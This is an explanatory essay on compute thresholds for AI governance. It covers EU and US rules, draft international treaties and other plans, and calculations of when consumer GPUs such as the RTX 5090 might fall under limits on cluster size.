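# Licensing or registering consumer computers above a compute threshold: proposals, feasibility and monitoring

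## What a compute threshold is and how it could reach home computers

A compute threshold is an amount or speed of computation above which a law or policy applies to an AI project or a machine. "Compute" means the computing power used to train or run AI, treated as a resource that can be counted. Governments have so far aimed these thresholds mainly at the companies that build the largest AI systems and at the data centres they use. Some researchers and many critics have asked what would happen if a threshold applied to home computers, so that a household had to register a fast computer or hold a licence for it. Most published plans exempt consumer hardware, and household licences come up more often in objections to the plans than in the plans themselves. People still discuss the idea because a fairly short argument seems to lead to it.

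### Training, running and the chips that do both

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer processes huge amounts of data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's output. Running the finished model, which specialists call inference, means computing an answer with weights that no longer change. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that training a leading model takes 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors, while running a copy of it takes only a few. A home computer that is far too weak to train a model can therefore still be of some use for running one.

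Every computer has a central processing unit (CPU), a general-purpose chip that works through varied instructions quickly. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does many simple calculations at once. Games need this because a screen has millions of points to colour, and AI needs it because training consists mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the present era of AI to 2010–2012, when researchers began training their systems on GPUs. Data-centre AI chips are related to gaming GPUs but are more specialised, with more memory and much faster links to neighbouring chips. Nvidia's H100, the usual standard for comparison, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

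Sources disagree on how far apart consumer and data-centre chips now are. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes data-centre chips as improving faster than consumer ones. It adds that Nvidia has artificially limited the AI performance of some consumer cards, and that chip makers have a commercial reason to do so, since businesses then buy the more expensive data-centre chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), however, describes Nvidia's best gaming cards as "not dramatically less powerful" for AI than its best data-centre chips, and arguably better value. Both can be right, because a card may compute reasonably fast on its own and still perform poorly when linked with ten thousand others.

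### The size of a job and the speed of a machine

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. A total in FLOP measures the size of a job. FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, measures the speed of a device. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, liken the total to the distance a car has travelled, and on that comparison FLOP/s is the reading on the speedometer. A simple product connects them:

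total FLOP = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × time

European law sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. At 30% of peak speed, the share Sastry and colleagues assume when they estimate training costs, one H100 would need about 1,070 years to do that much work, and 10,000 H100s would need 39 days. A chip with a tenth of the speed would need 10,700 years, and 100,000 such chips would need 39 days. Even a slow computer could therefore contribute to a training run above the threshold, given enough time or enough other machines.

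### Why regulators look at hardware

A government that wants some control over AI could try to control the data, the algorithms or the trained models. All of these are information, and anyone who has a copy can make another. Chips are objects. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why chips suit a regulator better:

- A large AI installation is hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, even before cooling.
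- Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a seller can refuse to hand it over.
- Officials can count chips and look up their speed.
- Few firms make them. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, one company (TSMC, in Taiwan) manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, one company (ASML, in the Netherlands) built the lithography machines that TSMC relied on, and Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs.

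The case also depends on how rare data-centre AI chips are. They made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so rules for them would leave almost everyone's computing unaffected.

Much of this applies less well to home computers. A government could still act at the factory or the shop, because a gaming PC's speed is on its specification sheet and few firms make its graphics chip. Once the PC is in someone's home, it is harder to find and take away, since it uses far less power than a data centre and looks like any other PC. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) argues for hardware regulation but advises governments to exclude small-scale computing. It remarks that "some things are better ungoverned" and warns that intrusive regulation could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes.

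### A limit on the job and a limit on the machine

People use "compute threshold" for two different rules. A training threshold limits or flags the total computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train one AI model. A device threshold applies to a machine, or a group of connected machines, above a certain speed.

The EU's AI Act sets the training threshold now in force. It is still 10^25 FLOP in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, after amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. Above the threshold, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" and so belongs in the class with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the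 model does not belong in that class. If the Commission disagrees, the developer has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, helps to identify which models count as general-purpose. One H100 could do that much computation in about eleven years.

The Commission's AI Office began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). By the end of August it had sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, had called the threshold "outdated" and wanted it raised, Euronews (2025) reported, but the amendments left it unchanged.

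The duty under Article 51 falls on whoever develops a model and puts it on the market, so owning a computer, even one with a fast graphics card, does not create any obligation to the Commission. A device threshold, by contrast, applies because of what the machine could do, whether the owner is training a model, playing a game or has left it switched off. Only this second type of rule could lead to licensing a computer.

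The United States briefly had both kinds of threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. They also had to report the existence and location of any computing cluster in a single data centre with sufficiently fast internal links and a speed above 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100 chips, far more than a home computer has. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

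The two limits are connected, which is how a limit on training could come to affect home computers. A ban on large training runs is easy to break in secret if nobody knows who has the machines. The plan Barnett sets out, taken from a draft international agreement, therefore has states prohibit training above a threshold and also move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres. That size can be worked out from the training threshold using the product given earlier. To be confident of noticing any 10^25 FLOP training run completed within a year, a regulator would have to know about every group of roughly 1,070 H100s, or every group of eleven if the threshold were 10^23 FLOP.

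### Registering, licensing and watching

Under a device threshold, an owner might have to register a computer, obtain a licence or accept monitoring, and cars illustrate the difference. A number plate links a car to a name in a register, and nobody has to pass a test to get one. A driving licence is a permission that the state can refuse or withdraw. A tracker that logs the car's speed records what the driver does. A country can have any one of these without the others.

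Registration means a duty to record who owns a device. The cluster reports under the American order came close to that. A licence is permission that a person must have before buying, owning or using the device. Sastry and colleagues describe proposals to require a licence for access to large amounts of AI compute, which critics said would hinder competition and invite regulatory capture. IAPS notes that exporting high-end consumer GPUs to China already requires a licence. That rule applies to exporters, and American controls have included exceptions for consumer-grade chips. Monitoring means checking the computer's workload, the job it is doing.

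The comparison with cars is limited because police can catch a speeding driver from the roadside, without a tracker in the car, but nobody can tell from the street whether a graphics card in a house is rendering a game or training an AI model.

### How the argument gets to the living room

The reasoning that leads from data centres to households goes like this:

1. Catastrophically dangerous AI takes a great deal of compute to make.
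2. The amount it takes falls every year.
3. Home machines get faster.
4. At some point, a limit low enough to prevent the danger covers home machines.
5. A licence for such a machine does not show what its owner does with it.
6. Therefore somebody has to watch what the machine does.

Each step is a claim to be examined, and the argument needs all of them.

There is good evidence that compute is generally linked to danger, but there are exceptions. Heim and colleagues report that the compute behind leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, and that performance on the training task improves predictably as compute grows. But AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10^23 operations to train. Sastry and colleagues also cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. The amount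 of compute needed for a dangerous model also depends on the definition of "dangerous", since a wider definition takes less compute to meet. Barnett's definition includes models that could substantially help to develop a harmful successor, or that somebody could modify into one.

The compute needed for a given ability is almost certainly falling, but how fast is uncertain. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60 times less compute each year. A thousandfold drop would take a little over six years at the slow end and less than two at the fast end, so any forecast of when home computers will matter is very uncertain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes other ways to stay under a training threshold. Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one, or let a model compute for longer on each question, which can make it more capable without further training.

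The claim about faster home machines is probably the safest of the six if the limit is fixed in FLOP/s. If lawmakers instead define the limit relative to current data-centre chips, whether home computers reach it depends on the gap between consumer and data-centre chips. IAPS sees signs that this gap is growing but warns that the trend could reverse.

Whether a compute threshold ever covers home computers depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to catch the most advanced models can rise as those models grow, which is what CCIA wanted in Brussels. Heim and colleagues expect a small number of developers to stay ahead for as long as more compute keeps producing better models, and regulators could still reach those few. A threshold meant to keep one fixed, dangerous ability out of everyone's hands has to fall as that ability takes less compute to achieve, and only this kind would reach home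 computers. Even then, lawmakers could exempt consumer devices and accept the risk. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* favours an exemption, on the ground that restrictions would probably not justify their cost. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), by contrast, lists limits on sales of consumer compute, and possibly mandatory monitoring of certain hardware, among its measures for a halt. Barnett extends the trend to the point where a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model, and concludes that governing AI through compute would by then likely be infeasible. This is a reason to act earlier, on data centres, rather than a proposal to license households.

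Home hardware could also become a concern long before anyone could train a dangerous model on it. If somebody trains such a model in a data centre and the weights get out, a few GPUs may be enough to run it. Restricting its use would then mean monitoring even small clusters, which Barnett thinks may prove prohibitively difficult.

A licence would reveal only so much about how people use a computer. Sastry and colleagues make this point about data centres, where knowing who owns the chips and where they are gives only limited information about their use. It is less certain that a government would therefore have to monitor use. It could punish harmful use after the fact, as it does with most tools, though a penalty is little help if the harm is too large to repair. It could also try to have manufacturers build home machines that are bad at the forbidden task, much as today's game consoles make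 it difficult to run arbitrary software.

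## What has been proposed for consumer hardware

Published plans for controlling AI hardware range from leaving home computers alone to closing the factories that make advanced chips. The most detailed plans would not require households to hold a licence, but some could affect home users by limiting what manufacturers sell or by defining "AI chip" broadly enough to include a fast graphics card.

### Plans that exempt home computers

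The simplest policy is to exempt consumer hardware, as Sastry and colleagues do, although they consider some strict controls for AI chips. These include a global registry with a unique identifier for each chip, and "kill switches" that could turn hardware off remotely if somebody used it maliciously, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI researchers discuss risks and potential regulations*. They acknowledge that the exemption leaves a gap, because a protein-folding model such as AlphaFold 2 takes little compute but could help somebody make a pathogen. Governments would need other policies for such models.

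Shavit (2023) also designed a monitoring scheme that would not restrict consumer devices. It is meant to give governments high confidence that nobody is using large quantities of specialised AI chips for a training run that breaks agreed rules. Inspectors can ignore gaming PCs as long as such a run needs specialised chips in bulk, but the exemption would undermine the scheme if the run could be done without them.

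*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also favours an exemption. It rejects two alternatives, a register of consumer hardware and a ban on sales.

### A limit of sixteen data-centre chips

Two closely related texts would regulate groups of chips and leave smaller holdings mostly unregulated. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a longer version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which keeps the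 main numbers but gives the United States and China much more control. Both texts present their numbers as best guesses, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

Both texts include the rule in Barnett's plan that countries must move large clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities, and they set the limit at 16 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of a single Nvidia H100. The same limit in two other units is:

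16 × 990 TFLOP/s = 15,840 TFLOP/s

15,840 TFLOP/s × 16 bits = 253,440 TPP

A TFLOP/s is a trillion FLOP/s. Total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in American export controls, is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose that limit partly to spare hobbyists, since very few individuals own that much hardware and nobody would reach it by accident with a few old games consoles. They also doubt that governments could find much smaller clusters. They write that a site with 10,000 chips is probably easy to locate, but that finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The book gives eight chips as a clearly safe limit. A note to the draft treaty describes 16 as probably still safe for some time, and Scher and colleagues think the limit may have to come down to eight.

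A limit on clusters needs a rule for when separate machines count as one. Under both texts, chips form a single cluster if they are in the same place, if the combined data rate between the machines holding them exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if their owners network them to work on a job together. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits because internet connections outside data centres are slower than that, so two neighbours with good broadband would not automatically become a cluster. The rule about working together has no minimum speed, so friends who pooled their PCs over ordinary broadband to train a model could form a cluster if their chips counted as AI chips and added up to more than 16 H100s. Both texts also forbid breaking up a cluster to escape the limit, so somebody with 20 H100s could not split them between two houses.

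The rule about chips in the same place is also broad, because it covers chips that nobody has connected or even unpacked. It could apply to a computer shop's stockroom if the graphics cards there counted as AI chips.

### What a small owner could still do

People with fewer chips could keep them at home but would still face limits on training. Both texts allow any training run below 10^22 FLOP without oversight, require a report before any run between 10^22 and 10^24, and ban anything larger. The ban on further training of a finished model starts lower, at 10^23 FLOP, because anyone can already download the weights of many powerful models, and the drafters think governments could prevent large modifications to those models but not their use.

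| Total computation | What happens above it | Time to reach it on one H100 | Time to reach it on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Report required before the run | 117 days | 7.3 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on further training of a finished model | 3.2 years | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training | 32 years | 2 years |

These times are based on using 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and running the chip at half its peak speed. Scher and colleagues call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. With 16-bit numbers and 30% of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about 24 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and nearly seven years to reach 10^24.

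If nobody outside a monitored facility has more than 16 H100s, a banned training run would take two years. Few people would attempt a run that long, so inspectors would not have to check small owners. But two years is not very long for a determined group, and Scher and colleagues reasonably call such a run "somewhat impractical" rather than impossible.

Someone whose hardware is well below the cluster limit could still be subject to the rules on training. A hobbyist who trained a model on a single H100 for four months would exceed 10^22 FLOP and have to report the run in advance. Under the draft treaty, the hobbyist would have to hand over all the training code, estimate the total computation and give officials supervised access to the data. If the international agency does not respond within 30 days, the run is approved, although the agency can extend that period. The proposal by Scher and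 colleagues is much stricter. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be present and approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Such visits to a hobbyist's home seem unlikely, and without any monitoring of small owners, the inspectors would probably not learn of the run unless the hobbyist reported it.

### Whether a gaming card is an AI chip

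Both texts define AI chips as specialised circuits "designed primarily for AI computations" and give GPUs as an example. The term may also include hardware that was designed for other uses but can be effectively repurposed, and both texts leave the precise definition to an unwritten annex. A fast gaming card could fit that description, since IAPS regards some consumer GPUs as potential substitutes for data-centre ones.

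Scher and colleagues give conflicting hints about whether gaming cards would count as AI chips. They write that factory inspectors could recognise current AI chips by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive type, and by their specialised circuits for multiplying tables of numbers. This test would exclude most gaming cards, which normally use another type of memory. But they also write that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, so their definitions rely on the total speed of a cluster.

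The answer matters most for chip sales. Countries would have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of AI chips and notice anyone building a new cluster. Scher and colleagues say they mean sales of more than one H100-equivalent. They considered and rejected a formal register of all such chips and sales. They expect few stray chips to remain once governments have catalogued the clusters, and whistleblowers to report people who build new clusters.

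Other articles in the same agreement go further and would have an international body authorise and track every sale or transfer of AI chips, with 14 days' notice of each planned transfer. Even disposing of a broken AI chip would require supervision. The body would normally approve sales between member countries. If a gaming card counted as an AI chip, these rules, read literally, would apply to somebody selling an old one online. The drafters surely do not intend that, since they rejected a register. They would need either a definition that excludes gaming cards or an exception for small sales, and neither text has one yet.

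The online appendix to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* described AI chips as tens to thousands of times better at AI work than standard computers, meaning ordinary CPUs. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which answers the philosopher William MacAskill's criticism of the book, one reader objected that the fair comparison was with consumer GPUs, because their owners would be the first people affected by the proposed rules. The reader doubted that an H100 was thousands of times better than those GPUs.

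One drafter of the appendix largely agreed. The drafter wrote that the gap between an H100 and the best consumer GPUs is probably less than tenfold, and that some desktop GPUs Nvidia markets for AI are often within a factor of three. The drafter expected those desktop GPUs to count as AI chips and be controlled. The drafter thought banning top-of-the-range consumer GPUs would be "not so bad", but banning laptops would be very costly or impossible. The drafter held these opinions weakly and wanted to leave the definition to the treaty's technical body. Another participant noted that the chips also differ in memory, with 80 gigabytes in an H100, 16 in Nvidia's RTX 5080 gaming card and 32 in its RTX 5090.

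This exchange is informal, but it is the clearest available evidence of the drafters' views on the most powerful home computers. They want to protect ordinary computers and would accept some restrictions on the fastest graphics cards. MacAskill denied opposing government monitoring of compute and said it seemed good for society to have more options. He disagreed with the book mainly over its confidence that superintelligence would be fatal and its demand for a worldwide halt.

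Scher and colleagues propose a search for existing chips that would not reach most homes. It would find clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest of the covered clusters within two years. Their timetable for registering clusters lists "Never" for a single H100.

Police could look for the smaller clusters by examining sales records, offering to buy chips, or posing as dealers in sting operations. From the first day, any chip that received security or performance updates would also have to run software that reports its location. Scher and colleagues expect this to work mainly on individuals, since a government could refuse the updates. If the definition of an AI chip included gaming cards, owners might have to choose between a security fix and keeping the card's location private.

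### Who could lower the limit

Under both texts, the director-general of the technical body could immediately change the size at which a cluster is covered if waiting would create a security risk. The change would need an executive council's approval to last beyond 30 days.

In the draft treaty, the council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The council would first seek consensus and vote if it had not reached it within 24 hours. A quorum is two-thirds of the council, and a decision needs only a majority of those voting, so six countries could keep a lower limit in force. In the MIRI agreement, the council starts with only the United States and China, and either could block the change. Neither procedure involves amending the treaty or getting approval from national parliaments.

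The limit would probably have to fall if AI research continued freely. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, which is the slowest of the rates Barnett gives. The size of cluster worth monitoring would shrink just as fast. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers once those became dangerous, and write that even if it were possible, it is "certainly not morally desirable". Progress can also come in jumps, so a council might have little warning that its limit had become too high. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about two years' worth of these savings by itself.

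Scher and colleagues propose restricting research. Their draft treaty covers training methods "optimized for use on widely available or consumer hardware", and governments would have to monitor or ban work on them, depending on how the international agency classified it. The proposal narrows this to methods that would allow someone to develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or that were designed to get around the limits on training. Teaching or publishing banned research would also be prohibited.

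Households would thus go unmonitored because researchers had agreed to be monitored. This is a good exchange for most people, since few will ever invent a training method, but it would seriously restrict the much smaller group who might, including hobbyists who share ways of training models on gaming PCs. The monitoring of researchers would also have to work almost everywhere, because one published discovery could make the limit of 16 chips unsafe.

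### Controls that wait until there are more devices

*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, sets out a policy called Plan A, which it describes as "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander presented the scenario on the blog Astral Codex Ten in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) and explains its hardware rules in a later post there, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

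Most of the rules would apply to businesses. Factories that make AI chips, companies that buy them and data centres that house them would register with the government and accept inspections. A buyer such as Google would need permission to resell the chips. Eventually, either government would be able to stop the chips in the data centres from working.

Plan A leaves consumer devices alone at first. It estimates that training one leading model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which Alexander thinks not even the Chinese government could gather in secret. If the world had many more devices, the same amount of computing power would be a smaller share of the total and easier to collect unnoticed. Plan A therefore says governments might need to step in if production of consumer hardware seemed to be heading for about twice its current level.

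Alexander says production would reach that level in the mid-2030s at recent growth rates, which implies growth of around 8% a year. It could happen sooner if advanced AI caused an economic boom.

Plan A suggests two remedies, which governments could use separately or together:

- Under a cap-and-trade system, as in some schemes for limiting pollution, a government would set a ceiling on total production and issue permits that companies could buy and sell.
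- Manufacturers would redesign consumer chips so that people could not use them to train AI.

If governments used both, they would cap ordinary chips and allow unlimited production of redesigned ones.

Alexander says that nobody would need a licence for a phone or laptop, or lose one they already had, and that at worst buyers would pay a tax until redesigned chips were ready. The cap could be harsher than the comparison with a tax suggests. It would fix the number of devices and let the price rise until demand fell to match, whereas a tax adds a known amount to the price and lets people buy as many devices as they like. If people wanted far more devices than the cap allowed, prices could rise steeply, and poorer households would be the first to go without. The cap would still intrude on privacy much less than a register, because nobody would have to tell the government what they owned.

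Alexander also compares Plan A with American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, but the rules change little for everyone else. The medicine rules are stricter than Plan A in that pharmacies record each sale to a patient in a database that doctors can consult, while Plan A has no similar record for laptop buyers.

Household licences entered this debate as something people feared the plan would require. After critics called the plan a "global panopticon", Alexander discussed in part of the post whether people would need a licence for a phone or laptop. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, one reader reminded another that the plan would restrict consumer hardware only if demand for home computing, and supply with it, grew rapidly.

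Another objection to the trigger appeared in the comments on the AI Futures Project's launch post. One critic argued that researchers might discover and publish an algorithm so efficient that a superhumanly capable AI could run on modest hardware. Restricting giant data centres would then not be enough. The trigger would not help either, because it depends on how many devices the world makes, and a better algorithm would make existing devices more dangerous without adding any. Another participant replied that Plan A includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. A third estimated that about 90% of such progress depends on having a lot of compute, which would make a sudden discovery by a small group unlikely. If that estimate is right, controlling data centres also protects the exemption for home devices, because it slows the research that would make them dangerous. But the figure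 is only a commenter's estimate, and the trigger would be safer if it also took account of how much computation a dangerous model needs.

### Tracking every sale, or stopping production

Few proposals would plainly cover individual buyers, and most of those are only a sentence or two long. The best known is Yudkowsky's. He wrote in Time magazine in 2023 that governments should shut down large GPU clusters, cap the computing power used for training, and "track all GPUs sold". Gaming cards are GPUs, so taken literally this would mean a national or even worldwide register of graphics cards. Yudkowsky did not explain who would keep the records or whether a private owner would have to report selling a card to a friend. The treaty published with the book two years later is much more lenient towards small owners.

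In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of the AI company Inflection, proposed that the United States require "any consumer of Nvidia chips" to accept at least the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made to the White House, according to OODA Loop's *Are Computer Chip Based Chokepoints the Future of AI Compute* (2023). This comes closer to a licence, because a buyer who refused to sign would presumably not get the chips. But "consumer" here almost certainly means a business customer. One of the commitments was to watermark AI-generated content, which is relevant to a company that offers an AI service but has little to do with someone who wants to play games.

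*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* is the clearest example of a published paper that includes home hardware among the things a government might control. It covers limits on consumer sales and possible monitoring, but it is still far from a bill that would set a compute limit for home computers, create a licensing office and penalize people for owning an unlicensed machine.

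Other people would restrict the supply of chips, which would reduce the need to know who owns them. In the discussion of Plan A on the AI Futures Project's launch post, one participant preferred a version with heavy limits on compute supply and fewer attempts to stop algorithmic progress. The participant thought this version could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

*Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, a 2026 article reposted by Daily AI News, calls for shutting down much of the industry that builds advanced AI hardware. The author considers this feasible because the main suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany, but adds that governments might also have to include older technology, which would be harder. The author thinks consumers would lose little besides AI itself.

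That seems optimistic. Scher and colleagues note that some of the processes used to make AI chips also make smartphone chips, so closing those production lines would affect phones too. Gaming cards would probably be affected more, because they have so much in common with AI chips. A government that closed the lines would not need to license computers, and people could keep their existing graphics cards, but replacing them would become increasingly difficult.

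## When ordinary machines would cross the line

How close a home computer comes to a limit written for data centres depends on which quantity the limit applies to. The table compares the RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card in late 2026, with one H100 and with the treaty drafts' limit of 16 H100s.

| Measure | One H100 | One RTX 5090 | Card as a share of one H100 | Card as a share of 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
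| 16-bit speed, totals kept in 32 bits | 990 TFLOP/s | 210 TFLOP/s | 21% | 1.3% |
| 16-bit speed, totals kept in 16 bits | 990 TFLOP/s | 419 TFLOP/s | 42% | 2.6% |
| 32-bit speed outside the tensor cores | 67 TFLOP/s | 105 TFLOP/s | 156% | 9.8% |
| Memory | 80 GB | 32 GB | 40% | 2.5% |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 1.79 TB/s | 53% | 3.3% |
| Price | about $40,000 | $7,300–8,500 | 18–21% | 1.1–1.3% |

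The RTX 5090's specifications come from HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs*. The H100's come from NVIDIA's datasheet, except for its 32-bit speed, which comes from a hardware table by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Astral Codex Ten gives the H100's price. The RTX 5090 cost under $2,500 when Epoch AI wrote about it in August 2025. Its prices in the table are what third-party sellers were asking during a later shortage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages*.

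The card has two 16-bit speeds because its tensor cores, the circuits that multiply small tables of numbers and add up the results, can keep the running total in either 16 or 32 bits. The card runs at half speed with the 32-bit total. Training usually uses the 32-bit total because rounding errors build up over many additions, so 210 TFLOP/s is the fairer figure for training. The card is faster than an H100 at 32-bit arithmetic outside the tensor cores, so a law that counted only that speed would treat a gaming PC as more powerful than an H100.

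Manufacturers also advertise speeds that depend on sparsity, meaning that many of the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that Nvidia's version works only if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. This feature doubles the advertised speed. On its *GeForce RTX 5090* page, Nvidia advertises 3,352 "AI TOPS", or trillions of operations a second, which assumes both sparsity and 4-bit numbers. That is sixteen times the 210 in the table. If lawmakers set a limit of 990 trillion operations a second without specifying the precision, the card's advertised speed would be more than three times the limit.

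Total processing performance (TPP) removes much of this confusion because it accounts for bit length. Without sparsity, the card's best speeds at 4, 8 and 16 bits all come to about 6,700 TPP, or 42% of an H100. But drafters would still have to decide whether to count speeds that rely on shorter running totals. Reaching the 16-H100 limit takes 38 cards if those speeds count and 76 if they don't.

Ranking machines by memory gives yet another order. To write each token (a word or part of one), a computer running a language model must read the weights it is using from memory, so bandwidth, the rate at which it can read them, often matters more than arithmetic speed. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) describes a model with 70 billion weights stored in 4 bits each. The computer reads about 40 GB for every token, which limits a late-2024 MacBook Pro to 8–12 tokens a second.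 The current top MacBook Pro has 128 GB of memory, more than an H100, but less than a fifth of the H100's bandwidth. It can therefore run models that do not fit on an H100, but only slowly. A limit set at one H100's memory would cover a laptop that Apple first sold in November 2023.

### The crossing formula

Suppose a device has speed C, the law sets a limit T, and each year's new device is g times as fast as the last. After t years the speed is C × g^t. Setting that equal to T and taking natural logarithms gives the time until an ordinary new device reaches the limit:

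years to cross a fixed limit = ln(T ÷ C) ÷ ln(g)

For the RTX 5090 at 210 TFLOP/s, with hardware improving by 35% a year:

one H100: ln(990 ÷ 210) ÷ ln(1.35) = 1.55 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 5 years

16 H100s: ln(15,840 ÷ 210) ÷ ln(1.35) = 4.32 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 14 years

These times assume that the limit stays where it is. A regulator who lowers it to keep pace with better algorithms, dividing it by a factor a every year, shortens the wait:

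years to cross a falling limit = ln(T ÷ C) ÷ (ln(g) + ln(a))

If the limit fell by a factor of three each year (a = 3), new top gaming cards would reach it in 4.32 ÷ (0.30 + 1.10), or about 3 years, instead of 14. After three years, the limit would have fallen from 15,840 TFLOP/s to 587, while the performance of a new top gaming card would have risen from 210 TFLOP/s to 517. The two would meet about a month later.

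Slower machines cross the limit later, but a falling limit still reaches them soon. The next table keeps g at 1.35. Its top row represents the desktop GPUs that Nvidia markets for AI, which the treaty drafter estimates are often within a factor of three of data-centre chips. Consoles and phones fall roughly in the lower two rows.

| Starting speed | Years to one H100, fixed | Years to 16 H100s, fixed | Years to 16 H100s, limit divided by 3 each year |
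|---|---|---|---|
| 330 TFLOP/s (a third of an H100) | 3.7 | 12.9 | 2.8 |
| 210 TFLOP/s (RTX 5090) | 5.2 | 14.4 | 3.1 |
| 21 TFLOP/s (a tenth of the card) | 12.8 | 22.1 | 4.7 |
| 2.1 TFLOP/s (a hundredth of the card) | 20.5 | 29.8 | 6.4 |

A machine a tenth as fast as the card would cross a fixed limit nearly eight years after the card does, but it would cross the falling limit less than two years after. A regulator who kept lowering the limit would therefore soon have to deal with most of the country's computers as well as a few enthusiasts' PCs. Some enthusiasts would cross early even under a fixed limit, since four cards in one room reach it 4.6 years before one card does.

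The time also depends on g and a, which the following table varies for a single RTX 5090 and the limit of 16 H100s.

| Yearly hardware improvement | Fixed limit | a = 3 | a = 10 | a = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | never | 3.9 years | 1.9 years | 1.1 years |
| 20% | 24 years | 3.4 years | 1.7 years | 1.0 year |
| 35% | 14 years | 3.1 years | 1.7 years | 1.0 year |
| 62% | 9 years | 2.7 years | 1.6 years | 0.9 years |

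Hardware improvements matter a great deal if the limit is fixed, but hardly at all if it falls with algorithmic progress. Even if gaming cards never improved again, a limit that fell to a third of its previous value each year would reach today's card in four years.

### How fast home hardware improves

The 35% comes from Epoch AI's long-run trend, in which the 16-bit speed of chips used for AI has risen by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. Its *Trends in machine learning hardware* found the same doubling time for the 32-bit speed of general GPUs.

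Data-centre chips seem to improve faster than that. Del Sozzo and colleagues studied only Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and found a doubling time of 1.43 years at 16 bits, or about 62% a year. They argue that broader surveys give too much weight to chips few people use and wrongly separate tensor cores from other circuits. Both criticisms are reasonable, but they did not study home computers, so we can infer little about those machines from their higher rate.

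Gaming cards have recently improved more slowly. Epoch AI's hardware table gives 110 TFLOP/s for the RTX 2080 Ti of 2018 and 330 for the RTX 4090 of 2022. These figures appear to use the shorter running totals, so the comparable figure for the RTX 5090 is 419. On these figures, speed rose by about 23% a year from 2018 to the 5090's release in early 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* reports that 32-bit speed rose by 132% from the RTX 3090 to the 4090, but by only 27% from the 4090 to the 5090.

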